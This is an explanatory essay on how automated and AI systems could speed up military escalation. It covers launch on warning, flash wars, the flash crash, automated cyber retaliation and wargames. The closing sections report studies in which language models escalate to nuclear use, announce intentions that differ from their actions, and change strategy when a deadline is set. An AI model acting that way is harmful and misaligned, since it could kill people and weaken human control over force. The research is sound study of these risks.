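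Ellsberg used this reasoning in 1960 to criticise a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike more damaging, but a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed most of them on the ground. The plan would therefore have made waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union without making it much more dangerous to strike first. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos had the opposite effect. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) similarly concluded that the types of weapon and where they were based mattered more than their number, and that cutting numbers alone might reduce stability.

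Schelling allowed that some instability may be useful, just as a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if it makes quarrelsome passengers sit still. That argument is weaker for machines, which will not behave more carefully because a situation is unstable, although the governments that decide whether to deploy them might.

### Launch on warning

A government that can't protect its missiles well enough can plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads arrive, a policy known as launch on warning. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, collected by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that this was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American missile sites. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the United States adopted a "launch-under-attack" posture in 1979 because it feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy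 its Minuteman missiles and the command posts that controlled them.

A president would have only minutes to decide whether to launch. A RAND report from 1975 estimated that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine as 15 minutes. That leaves eight minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and get a decision. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the policy, told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the president would have roughly six. A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but added that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

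A few more minutes are valuable if they allow a second check. Suppose that on one day of a severe crisis there is a 2 percent chance of a nuclear attack. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of days without one. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.99}{0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.67.$$

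If a second system of the same quality then reports nothing, the chance falls back to 2 percent. A president willing to launch at 20 percent will do so if forced to decide on the first alarm, but not if there is time to wait for the second system. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100,000, the same alarm would raise it to only about 0.1 percent. False alarms are therefore most dangerous in a crisis. These figures are invented and assume the two systems do not share a flaw.

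Launch on warning reduces the risk that a real attack will prevent retaliation, but increases the risk of answering an attack that never happened. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response instead. Blair (2020) went further in *Loose cannons*. He wanted to abolish both launch on warning and the option of using nuclear weapons first, and to build a command system robust enough to order retaliation after an attack. Without such a system, waiting could leave the president unable to respond even if every submarine survived. Ball raised this objection to controlled nuclear war.

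Paul Bracken, a political scientist, thought the danger began before any missile was launched. According to The New York Review of Books, the central warning of his 1983 book, *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, was that the commands were so complex and tightly connected that it might be impossible to limit even an alert once it began. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken compared this with 1914, when no single leader or event pushed Europe into war. Each superpower's sensors monitored the other's forces, so precautions on one side could set off alarms on the other.

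Bracken gives an example from the Suez crisis of November 1956. American commanders received almost simultaneous reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Each report had an innocent explanation (the aircraft over Turkey were swans), but together they looked like the start of a Soviet offensive. People had time to investigate each report separately. A system built to respond to the pattern within minutes might not have allowed that.

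### Authority given in advance

Launch on warning keeps the decision with the president but allows very little time for it. Pre-delegation gives subordinates or machines advance authority to use force. As *Understanding Cyber Conflict* explains, American planners worried that an attack might kill the president or that commanders under fire might wait too long for an answer from Washington. The president could therefore specify in advance when commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority. Eisenhower approved such arrangements in the late 1950s, and Kennedy's advisers feared that they could lead to a launch nobody in Washington had ordered.

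Pre-delegation can, in principle, reduce the pressure to launch quickly. The Soviet officer Valery Yarynich argued that the Perimeter system did this. An enemy also gains less by killing the president if other people can retaliate. But pre-delegation also allows more people to start a nuclear war, each with a partial view of events. Bracken thought that during an alert the president would serve mainly as a safety catch on other people's triggers. If so, killing the president might free those people to launch instead of preventing them from doing so.

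Horowitz and colleagues describe the underlying conflict using the political scientist Scott Sagan's "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch on a valid order and must never launch without one. Sagan considered it effectively impossible to guarantee both. Locks and extra checks make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they add ways for a valid order to fail. A milder version of the dilemma applies to automated conventional weapons. An air-defence battery that fires only after several confirmations will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but also stop fewer missiles.

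A commander with advance authority can still hesitate, but software will carry out its instructions as fast as it can, even in circumstances that whoever wrote them never considered. Its owner has to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to treat something as an attack, without knowing how tense the crisis will be.

### Competition pushes the decision towards machines

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said at a *Washington Post* forum in March 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill. He said it would delegate authority to them only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that an opponent might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

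Suppose two sides, A and B, each have an air-defence network that takes five seconds to fire if a person must approve the shot and one second if no approval is needed. If only B drops the approval step, A's launchers may be destroyed before they can fire, so A has a reason to drop it too. Once both have done so, neither is faster than the other, and both have lost the chance for a person to notice a mistake. Schelling found the same problem in warning systems, where each side protects itself in ways that make it more likely to attack in error.

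Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) applied older ideas about deterrence to autonomous weapons. According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, it examines how two features of these weapons, greater speed and less human control, could affect arms races, crises and escalation during a war. The features reinforce each other because a military that wants the full benefit of speed has to remove the slowest step, usually a person.

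Governments may also react to speed that does not exist, because much of an AI system's military value is in its software, which outsiders can't count or photograph as they can missiles. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) brought together 14 experts, some of whom feared that nuclear states would lower their safety standards to stay ahead. It also warns that a state might adopt untested technology or change its nuclear doctrine merely because it believed an opponent's AI could defeat its ability to retaliate. In the model, a mistaken belief of this kind raises *L*₂ just as a real threat would.

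The pressure depends on how much a few seconds matter. A four-second advantage may decide a fight between an air-defence battery and an incoming missile, but it matters little to an army besieging a town. It gives a government no reason to automate the decision to go to war, unless leaders fear that a fast conventional defeat will leave them unable to decide anything. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks this fear could push nuclear states towards launch on warning and pre-delegation. Hurried leaders would also rely more on snap judgement and might be more willing to let an algorithm judge for them.

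### Giving time back

AI could also relieve the pressure. Horowitz argues that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders longer to think, making them less likely to attack in response to a false warning. If better software saved two of the eight minutes available in a submarine attack, a president would have eight minutes to decide instead of six. Machines could also pass on a launch order more reliably, so a president could wait longer before giving it.

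But a faster answer may still be wrong. There are too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so developers have to use simulated ones, and an enemy may try to fool the system or corrupt its data. The two minutes are most useful if people spend them checking the warning against an independent source. Operators also have to trust the software about as much as it deserves, because an operator who distrusts a good system may waste the time it has saved. Horowitz expects them to trust new systems too much at first, then too little after the first accidents, and only later to judge them accurately.

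Horowitz gives good reasons to expect governments to keep control. Leaders dislike limits on their choices about escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, which discourages them from fielding algorithms they can't test properly. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments with the United States that year, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. These promises are hard to verify and barely cover conventional weapons, but they are easy to keep because leaders already want this control.

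The competitive argument and the argument for control could each be right about different systems. Leaders have most reason to keep personal control of nuclear weapons and least reason to approve each shot by a ship's missile defences. It is harder to decide how much control they should keep over weapons between these extremes, such as a network that can fire long-range conventional missiles at an enemy's radars and airfields.

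### Does a secure arsenal make states more careful?

Horowitz mainly argues that a nuclear state's confidence in its second-strike capability largely determines how much risk it will take with AI. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept more risk of accidents to improve its chance of retaliating. He presents this as a tendency, other things being equal, and says the evidence to settle the matter does not yet exist.

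The United States fits the claim fairly well, since its submarines are very hard to find and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for automating nuclear decisions. In 2016, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he wanted a crew on board the B-21 bomber, which was then in development. American launch policy fits less well, because the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, almost two decades after it first had missile submarines. Horowitz could reply that the command system was still vulnerable, so leaders were less confident than the submarines alone would suggest. That is reasonable, but it makes confidence harder to measure, and an observer could be tempted to infer it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

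Russia only partly fits the theory. In 2018 President Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz connects this interest to Russia's conventional weakness, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. But a country with weak conventional forces can still be confident that it could retaliate, and Russia has a large nuclear arsenal that includes submarines and mobile missiles. The Soviet Union fits the theory better because it built Perimeter out of fear of losing its leaders.

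Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation because they see themselves as vulnerable, but he does not report that either has automated anything. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 offers some support because it orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine, and the law may be partly a bluff, but it does delegate authority in advance, as the theory predicts. The evidence for Pakistan is weaker. In 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the call required little sacrifice and does not show how Pakistan manages its own arsenal.

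China, which Horowitz does not use as an example, fits his claim least well. For decades it had a small and vulnerable nuclear force, yet it apparently kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles and did not plan to launch on warning. The Pentagon now reports that China is developing the ability to launch on warning while its arsenal is becoming larger and more secure. This is evidence about launch policy, not AI, and China may have lacked the early-warning equipment before. Still, vulnerability did not make China hurry in the way the theory would suggest.

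The type of government could also explain these few cases. Horowitz notes that autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that won't disobey. The United States, Britain and France are democracies with secure forces, while Russia and North Korea are autocracies, so the pattern could be due to either the type of government or the security of the forces. The two explanations are hard to separate because there are only nine nuclear states and most of the relevant decisions are secret.

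AI might also change how confident states are that their forces would survive a first strike. Drones and sensors could make it easier to track mobile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike practical, because an attacker has to find all the launchers at about the same time and hit them before they move. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be 20 km away half an hour after a drone spotted it. A cautious government might still worry, and begin to automate before the threat was real.

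His theory seems most useful for showing where to look for dangerous nuclear automation, and it applies less to conventional forces. A government with safe submarines can still lose radars and airfields within minutes of the first shot, so it has the same reason as any other to let machines defend them.

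## How automated systems can escalate against each other

When both sides in a dispute let machines defend their forces, the machines will react to each other as well as to people. These reactions could cause a rapid, unintended escalation, known as a flash war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how one could begin, and Paul Scharre makes a similar argument in *Army of None*.

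### From a false alarm to real fire

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, imagine a crisis in which both sides think war may break out and have swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that waits for a person to assess an attack may not survive it, so each side has programmed its drones to react within a fraction of a second. Then one side's software detects something that looks like an attack, perhaps a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame or a sudden turn by the other swarm. The first swarm fires, the second fires back, and the first fires again.

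Automated systems can escalate against each other after a single error at the first step. From then on, each side's software correctly detects that the other is shooting, so better sensors would not end the exchange.

False alarms in the Cold War began in similar ways. In one case, someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an early-warning system. People had time to check again and catch these mistakes, but swarms at close range act too quickly for that. Engineers also can't test beforehand how opposing systems will interact, because neither side has access to the other's software.

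Altmann and Sauer both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that the escalation spiral they describe would not arise if only one side had such weapons, and that swarms need not escalate in every case.

Scharre gives the example of a 2013 dispute between China and Japan. China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Japan then announced it would shoot down drones entering its territory, and China said it would treat a shootdown as an act of war and strike back. People were in charge of both policies, but if each government had written its policy into software, a drone that strayed off course could have started a fight without anyone making a further decision.

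Heather Roff, a researcher whom Scharre interviewed, worries more about networks of robots than about a single robot. She imagines automated patrols on both sides of the India-Pakistan border that are linked to other weapons and allowed to escalate in self-defence.

### When replies grow

A simple model shows when such an exchange gets worse. Suppose that each reply is *k* times as strong as the move it answers. If the first move has strength *F*₀, the strength after *n* replies is

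$$F_n = F_0 k^n.$$

Force grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

| *k* | Strength of the 10th reply | Strength of the 50th reply | Total force used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 times the first move | 0.005 times | 10 times |
| 1.0 | The same | The same | 51 times |
| 1.1 | 2.6 times | 117 times | 1,281 times |
| 1.2 | 6.2 times | 9,100 times | About 54,600 times |

If each reply is 1.1 times as strong as the move it answers (*k* = 1.1), the fiftieth reply is 117 times as strong as the first move, whether the exchange takes fifty days or fifty seconds. The spiral happens at either speed, but a fast exchange removes leaders' chance to stop it. They could order a weaker reply on any of the fifty days, but in fifty seconds they don't have time to change the *k* that the programmers set.

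The two sides can have different values of *k*, in which case the fighting grows if the product of the two values is greater than 1. If A replies with 0.9 times the force it receives and B with 1.2 times, each round multiplies the force by 1.08, so the fighting grows despite A's restraint. A could stop the growth alone by keeping its replies below 83 percent of the force it receives, but it would need to know B's value to calculate that limit.

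Neither side has to be aggressive for *k* to exceed 1. If both program their weapons to match the enemy's force exactly, but the software overestimates that force by 10 percent, *k* is 1.1. People make the same mistake, and a well-calibrated machine might do better than they do. In a 2003 experiment, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues asked pairs of volunteers to press on each other's fingers exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and the force rose by more than a third with each turn.

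Real weapons do not have a constant *k*. A ship's gun that only shoots down incoming missiles has a *k* of zero, because it sends nothing back. A battery that automatically fires at the source of incoming shells might have a *k* of about 1. The value can also jump when a reply crosses a threshold that triggers a different rule. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes automated defence policies that start small but counterattack too strongly, so that each reply crosses a deeper boundary and sets off the next. The scenario, which ends with almost everyone dead, is not evidence that armed forces would write such rules. But it does include the effect of thresholds, which the formula leaves out. A single missile fired at a capital city crosses several thresholds, even though a large increase in jamming may cross none.

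### A textbook for $23.7 million

Altmann and Sauer point out that runaway interactions between algorithms already happen in civilian life. Their simplest example is an out-of-print textbook on Amazon, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. When a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy in spring 2011, used copies started at $35.54 and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

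Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by watching the prices for several days. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268,$$

an increase of about 27 percent a day.

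Each seller's pricing rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered it, so it had to charge more than profnath. Prices rose because the two sellers' factors multiplied together exceeded 1, although one of them was below 1.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath reset its price to $106.23. Because bordeebook's rule hadn't changed, its price fell too, to $134.97, which is again 1.270589 times profnath's.

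This spiral was slow enough that the sellers probably had weeks to notice it. At 27 percent a day, a price of $135 would take about seven weeks to reach the peak. At one round of repricing a second, it would have taken 51 seconds. A slow pace gives people a chance to intervene only if somebody is watching. Governments would pay more attention to gunfire than these sellers paid to their prices, which they had little reason to watch because nobody bought the book and the absurd price cost them nothing.

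### The flash crash

The other civilian case did far more damage. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline and analyses trading records from the market where the collapse started.

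That market traded E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast that meant selling.

High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. According to *Army of None*, high-frequency algorithms exchanged 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

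At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. It then reopened the market with an auction. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010), CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and leading to the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single event cannot show what would have happened without it. Still, the timing fits CME's account, and the pause could have worked by giving buyers time to return while no sale could push the price lower.

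The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

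The flash crash is a less clear example of a spiral than the textbook. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They also found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000. The crash therefore happened partly because one very large order overwhelmed the available buyers. Deception may also have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later admitted manipulating the E-mini market that day with large orders that he cancelled before anyone could accept them, although his program was reportedly off during the steepest fall.

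The finding about the high-frequency traders is more worrying for weapons designers than a malfunction would be. The traders' programs behaved as they did on other days, but the outcome was different because the market had changed. An armed force could test its software thoroughly in ordinary conditions and still miss such a problem.

### How war differs from a market

Markets have a common authority that can stop everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards, but no authority can stop both sides in a war or undo the deaths. Bradford Tousley, then a senior official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, liked the comparison with automated trading but told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military". Each side would have to build its own circuit breakers.

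But war also has physical limits that a market lacks, such as the supply of ammunition. Suppose that two sides have 200 missiles each, the first move is a single missile and *k* is 1.1. After 38 salvos they will have fired about 364 missiles between them. The side whose turn comes next will have 27 left when the rule requires 37, so the exchange cannot reach a fiftieth reply. Fighting also lowers *k* over time by destroying launchers and radars, whereas trading programs do not destroy each other. But expecting to lose weapons can have the opposite effect if the software is programmed to fire them before the enemy can hit them.

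In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre warned that a runaway autonomous weapon could keep attacking its own side until it ran out of ammunition. That limit would be a poor safeguard if 364 missiles had already landed.

Tousley was not worried about a flash war, because even a hypersonic missile might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. If each side waited for the other's missile to land before replying, fifty replies at that range would take nearly 17 hours. Scharre largely agrees. He thinks a physical war is unlikely to spiral out of control in seconds, and that accidents with autonomous weapons would probably develop over minutes and hours.

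This reassurance holds only if each side has programmed its weapons to wait for a hit before firing back. If they reply as soon as they detect a launch, both sides could fire most of their missiles while the first is still in the air. As in the ten-second exchange across the river, travel time would then delay the damage without slowing the fighting.

People may also need longer than the flight time to understand what has gone wrong. CNAS gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where the chain of failures took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. A commander might be able to order a ceasefire without a full explanation, but would probably hesitate if the alarm might be real.

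Separate command systems also limit a local fight. If a border gun has no connection to the missile brigade behind it, the gun can use up its ammunition without triggering a missile launch. Someone has to report the fight and someone else has to decide to widen it. The networks that worry Roff would remove these human steps by letting one weapon's alarm activate others.

Posts that run the same software can fail together even if no network connects them. Human crews make different mistakes, but a thousand posts running the same program may all make the same one. Suppose that on a tense day each post has a one in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake. If the errors are independent, there will be one mistaken shot on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the errors all come from the same flaw and the same trigger, there is a one in 1,000 chance that every post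 will fire, and otherwise none will. The average is still one shot, but an opponent would find it much harder to believe that a thousand simultaneous shots were an accident.

### Where the brakes are weak

In short-range swarm combat, drones and bullets reach their targets almost immediately. Two drones 100 metres apart, each flying at 30 m/s, can collide in under two seconds, and a bullet crosses the same distance in about a ninth of a second. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, told Scharre that people would act as a circuit breaker and "just shut it down" if a swarm behaved strangely. Scharre replies that the swarm might be out of contact, or that the fault might prevent it from accepting the command. In a fight between swarms, the order could also come too late.

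Ammunition limits a fight between automated systems. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones. If each drone in a swarm that size carried explosives and could attack once, the swarm could make at most 103 attacks. Two such swarms might destroy each other before anyone understood why, but the fighting would then stop unless they were linked to other weapons. The danger grows with the number of drones and the number of links to other weapons.

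All three brakes on escalation are weak in cyber operations. An attacker can copy software at almost no cost, signals cross the world in a fraction of a second, and an attack can pass through computers that belong to neither side. Scharre considers a "flash cyberwar" a real possibility for these reasons. Tousley also made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare.

The best-known plan for automated cyber retaliation is MonsterMind, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), described to *Wired* in 2014. The software would look for patterns of internet traffic that indicated a foreign attack and block them, as older programs did. It would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to the *Wired* account quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). Snowden objected that somebody in China could make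 an attack look as if it came from Russia (The Moscow Times, *Snowden US Cyber Warfare Program Could Provoke War With Russia*, 2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reports only that the NSA planned the system, not that it used it. Scharre wrote in 2018 that there were no publicly known cases of automated hacking back, but that secrecy makes it hard to be sure.

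American officials disagreed about how much autonomy to allow in cyber operations. Tousley told Scharre that he wanted it only for cyber defence. Work was willing to let a machine decide on a counterattack in some cases, but he said the counterattack might crash an aeroplane by disabling a system nobody had meant to hit. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gave no guidance, because it exempted cyberweapons. Scharre, who worked on the directive, explains that including them would have made it much harder to get any policy approved.

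A flash cyberwar would probably disrupt more than it destroyed, at least at first. A system that replies within milliseconds has no time to break into a well-protected network, so it can use only the access it already has. The easiest target is the computer that sent the attack, but the attacker has often hijacked that computer from a third party. If the third party is in another country, the exchange could spread there even if no reply was stronger than the last. Defenders can also repair a software flaw once they discover that someone is exploiting it, so attackers may run out of flaws to use.

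Automated defence does not have to include retaliation, which is what would have made MonsterMind dangerous. In 2016 DARPA ran a contest, kept off the internet, in which seven computer systems found and exploited flaws in each other's software and repaired their own without human help. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, expected such tools to help defenders more than attackers overall. A system that only blocks attacks and repairs flaws has a *k* of zero, however fast it works.

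### Has a flash war ever happened?

There is no documented case of a flash war. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues wrote that there were no known instances of accidental war of any kind, although unintended escalation had occurred. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both use the flash crash to explain the danger and treat a military equivalent as a possibility. Scharre still posed that possibility as a question in a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

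In 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16 fired at the radar. Escalation between automated systems could start the same way, but in this case a pilot decided to fire, and the Patriot battery did not fire back.

Sceptics can point to a long record of premature predictions of war at machine speed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that it "is just 10 years away, and it always will be", and observes that information technology has so far left armed forces with more coordination problems and longer wars. Autonomous drones have since appeared in Ukraine, which makes the joke somewhat less accurate, although they were not fighting other machines.

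The lack of cases is only weak evidence that flash wars are unlikely, because armed forces have rarely created the conditions in which one could start. A flash war needs automated weapons on both sides that are close enough to fire at each other and permitted to do so. Most automatic weapons in service shoot down incoming missiles and do not attack whoever launched them.

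## When software advises on or chooses the response

When a gun only shoots down missiles, people still decide how to respond to the attacker. In a fast conflict, they may depend on software for that decision too.

Before a commander can respond to an attack, a staff has to work out what happened, draw up options and estimate how the enemy will react to each. If this takes 30 minutes and the situation changes every 10, the options are three changes out of date by the time the commander sees them. Software that produces options in a minute would solve this problem, so the staff has a reason to use it even if nobody wants to give a machine authority over weapons.

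Software can gradually take over the work of deciding how to respond. At first it may only summarise reports. Later it may list possible responses, recommend one, and eventually carry out its recommendation unless somebody objects. Until that last step a person approves every attack, but more and more of what that person knows comes from the software. A commander who rejects its recommendation may have no other plan ready and no time to make one.

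In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could speed up escalation while giving leaders more information than they can absorb.

### A fictional war with people in charge

*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), a story by three American officers in the military journal PRISM, describes a fictional war that begins without any fully autonomous weapon. In the story, set on 17 May 2024, the United States has a system called EARS that recommends military action, and China has a similar one called AMAS. Neither system may fire weapons, but China lets AMAS start preparations on its own in logistics, cyber operations, space and energy supply.

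| Time | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 4:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with secret weapons equipment on board |
| 4:47 | EARS reports Chinese cyber intrusions, satellite manoeuvres and automated logistics starting up |
| 5:00 | American commanders and the White House are discussing a response |
| 5:05 | AMAS reports a rise in American military communications |
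| 5:15 | American leaders order a show of force, as EARS recommends |
| 5:20 | Chinese leaders order a limited pre-emptive strike, as AMAS recommends |
| 7 seconds later | EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike |
| 6:24 | The fighting has stopped and millions are dead |

People approve every attack in this story, but the conflict escalates because each system treats the other side's precautions as signs of an attack. EARS detects preparations that AMAS started automatically, and AMAS then detects the messages the Americans send while discussing what to do. Consultation, which should slow a crisis down, makes this one worse. Bracken had a similar worry about Cold War alerts, but in that case people had to put the reports together.

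Price and colleagues compare the leaders' trust in the software to a driver's trust in a route-finding app. The driver doesn't know how the app chose the route but follows it because it is usually right. The national leaders' trust resembles automation bias. After the war, neither government can establish why its system gave the advice it did.

The comparison with drivers is weaker for nuclear weapons, because a wrong turn delays a driver by only a few minutes. The plot also depends on the leaders of two nuclear powers accepting extraordinary advice almost at once. It illustrates a danger that a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove, though it is not evidence that such a war is likely.

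### A wargame with thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame with human players set in a future confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies. The forces made wide use of AI and autonomous systems. Players could set how autonomously their systems operated, and they used these settings to signal resolve, a form of brinkmanship. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

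RAND concluded that different mixes of people and machines could change how a conflict escalates. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes the new combinations as people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring each other. Leaders who have lost only an unmanned ship may feel able to wait before responding, but if machines make the decisions for ships with crews, a fast mistake can kill sailors before anyone has judged the situation. The safest mix may not be the best deterrent, because RAND's researchers also thought manned forces might deter an opponent better than unmanned ones.

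They expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals humans use in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. They inferred this about future systems, and the game did not measure it. The example of the gun across the river that stopped firing suggests that the inference is plausible.

One game can show that a course of events is possible and draw attention to a step that planners had overlooked, but not how often those events would occur, because the same players might choose differently next time. This game also used no real autonomous forces, so the people running it had to assume how fast the machines would act and what mistakes they would make. The researchers called their work exploratory and recommended more games.

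### Early experiments with language models

Researchers can repeat a wargame many times if language models play it. These AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions and write arguments. They differ from the software that aims a ship's gun, but a military staff might well use one to compare responses to an attack.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight in each run. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, sometimes justifying their choices by the need to deter or to strike first. These results are now mainly of historical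 interest because the models date from 2023 or earlier.

That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 107 national security experts in 21 teams and to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model simulated 80 games, writing out a discussion among six imaginary players. In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Players first set rules for a new AI weapon. They then learn that it has killed members of the Chinese militia, and plan what to do next.

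GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. There were so few human teams that the test could have missed sizeable differences. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. Payne's later summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, is too simple.

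The models also handled instructions and portrayed people strangely. Players received three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. When the researchers added these to GPT-3.5's briefing, it fired on the Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per 100. Describing all the imaginary players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The imaginary players also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", so a leader who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would have seen little real disagreement.

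### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne's earlier argument about automated brinkmanship was a thought experiment, but in February 2026 Payne published an experiment with actual models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and itself once.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models received descriptions of the options but not the numerical scores Payne used to rank them.

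In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, which includes every option ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher options only threaten or prepare an attack on the enemy's homeland, so a weapon may have exploded in fewer games. Threats seldom made opponents retreat. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes.

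Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and that whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| Result | No deadline (9 games) | Deadline (12 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
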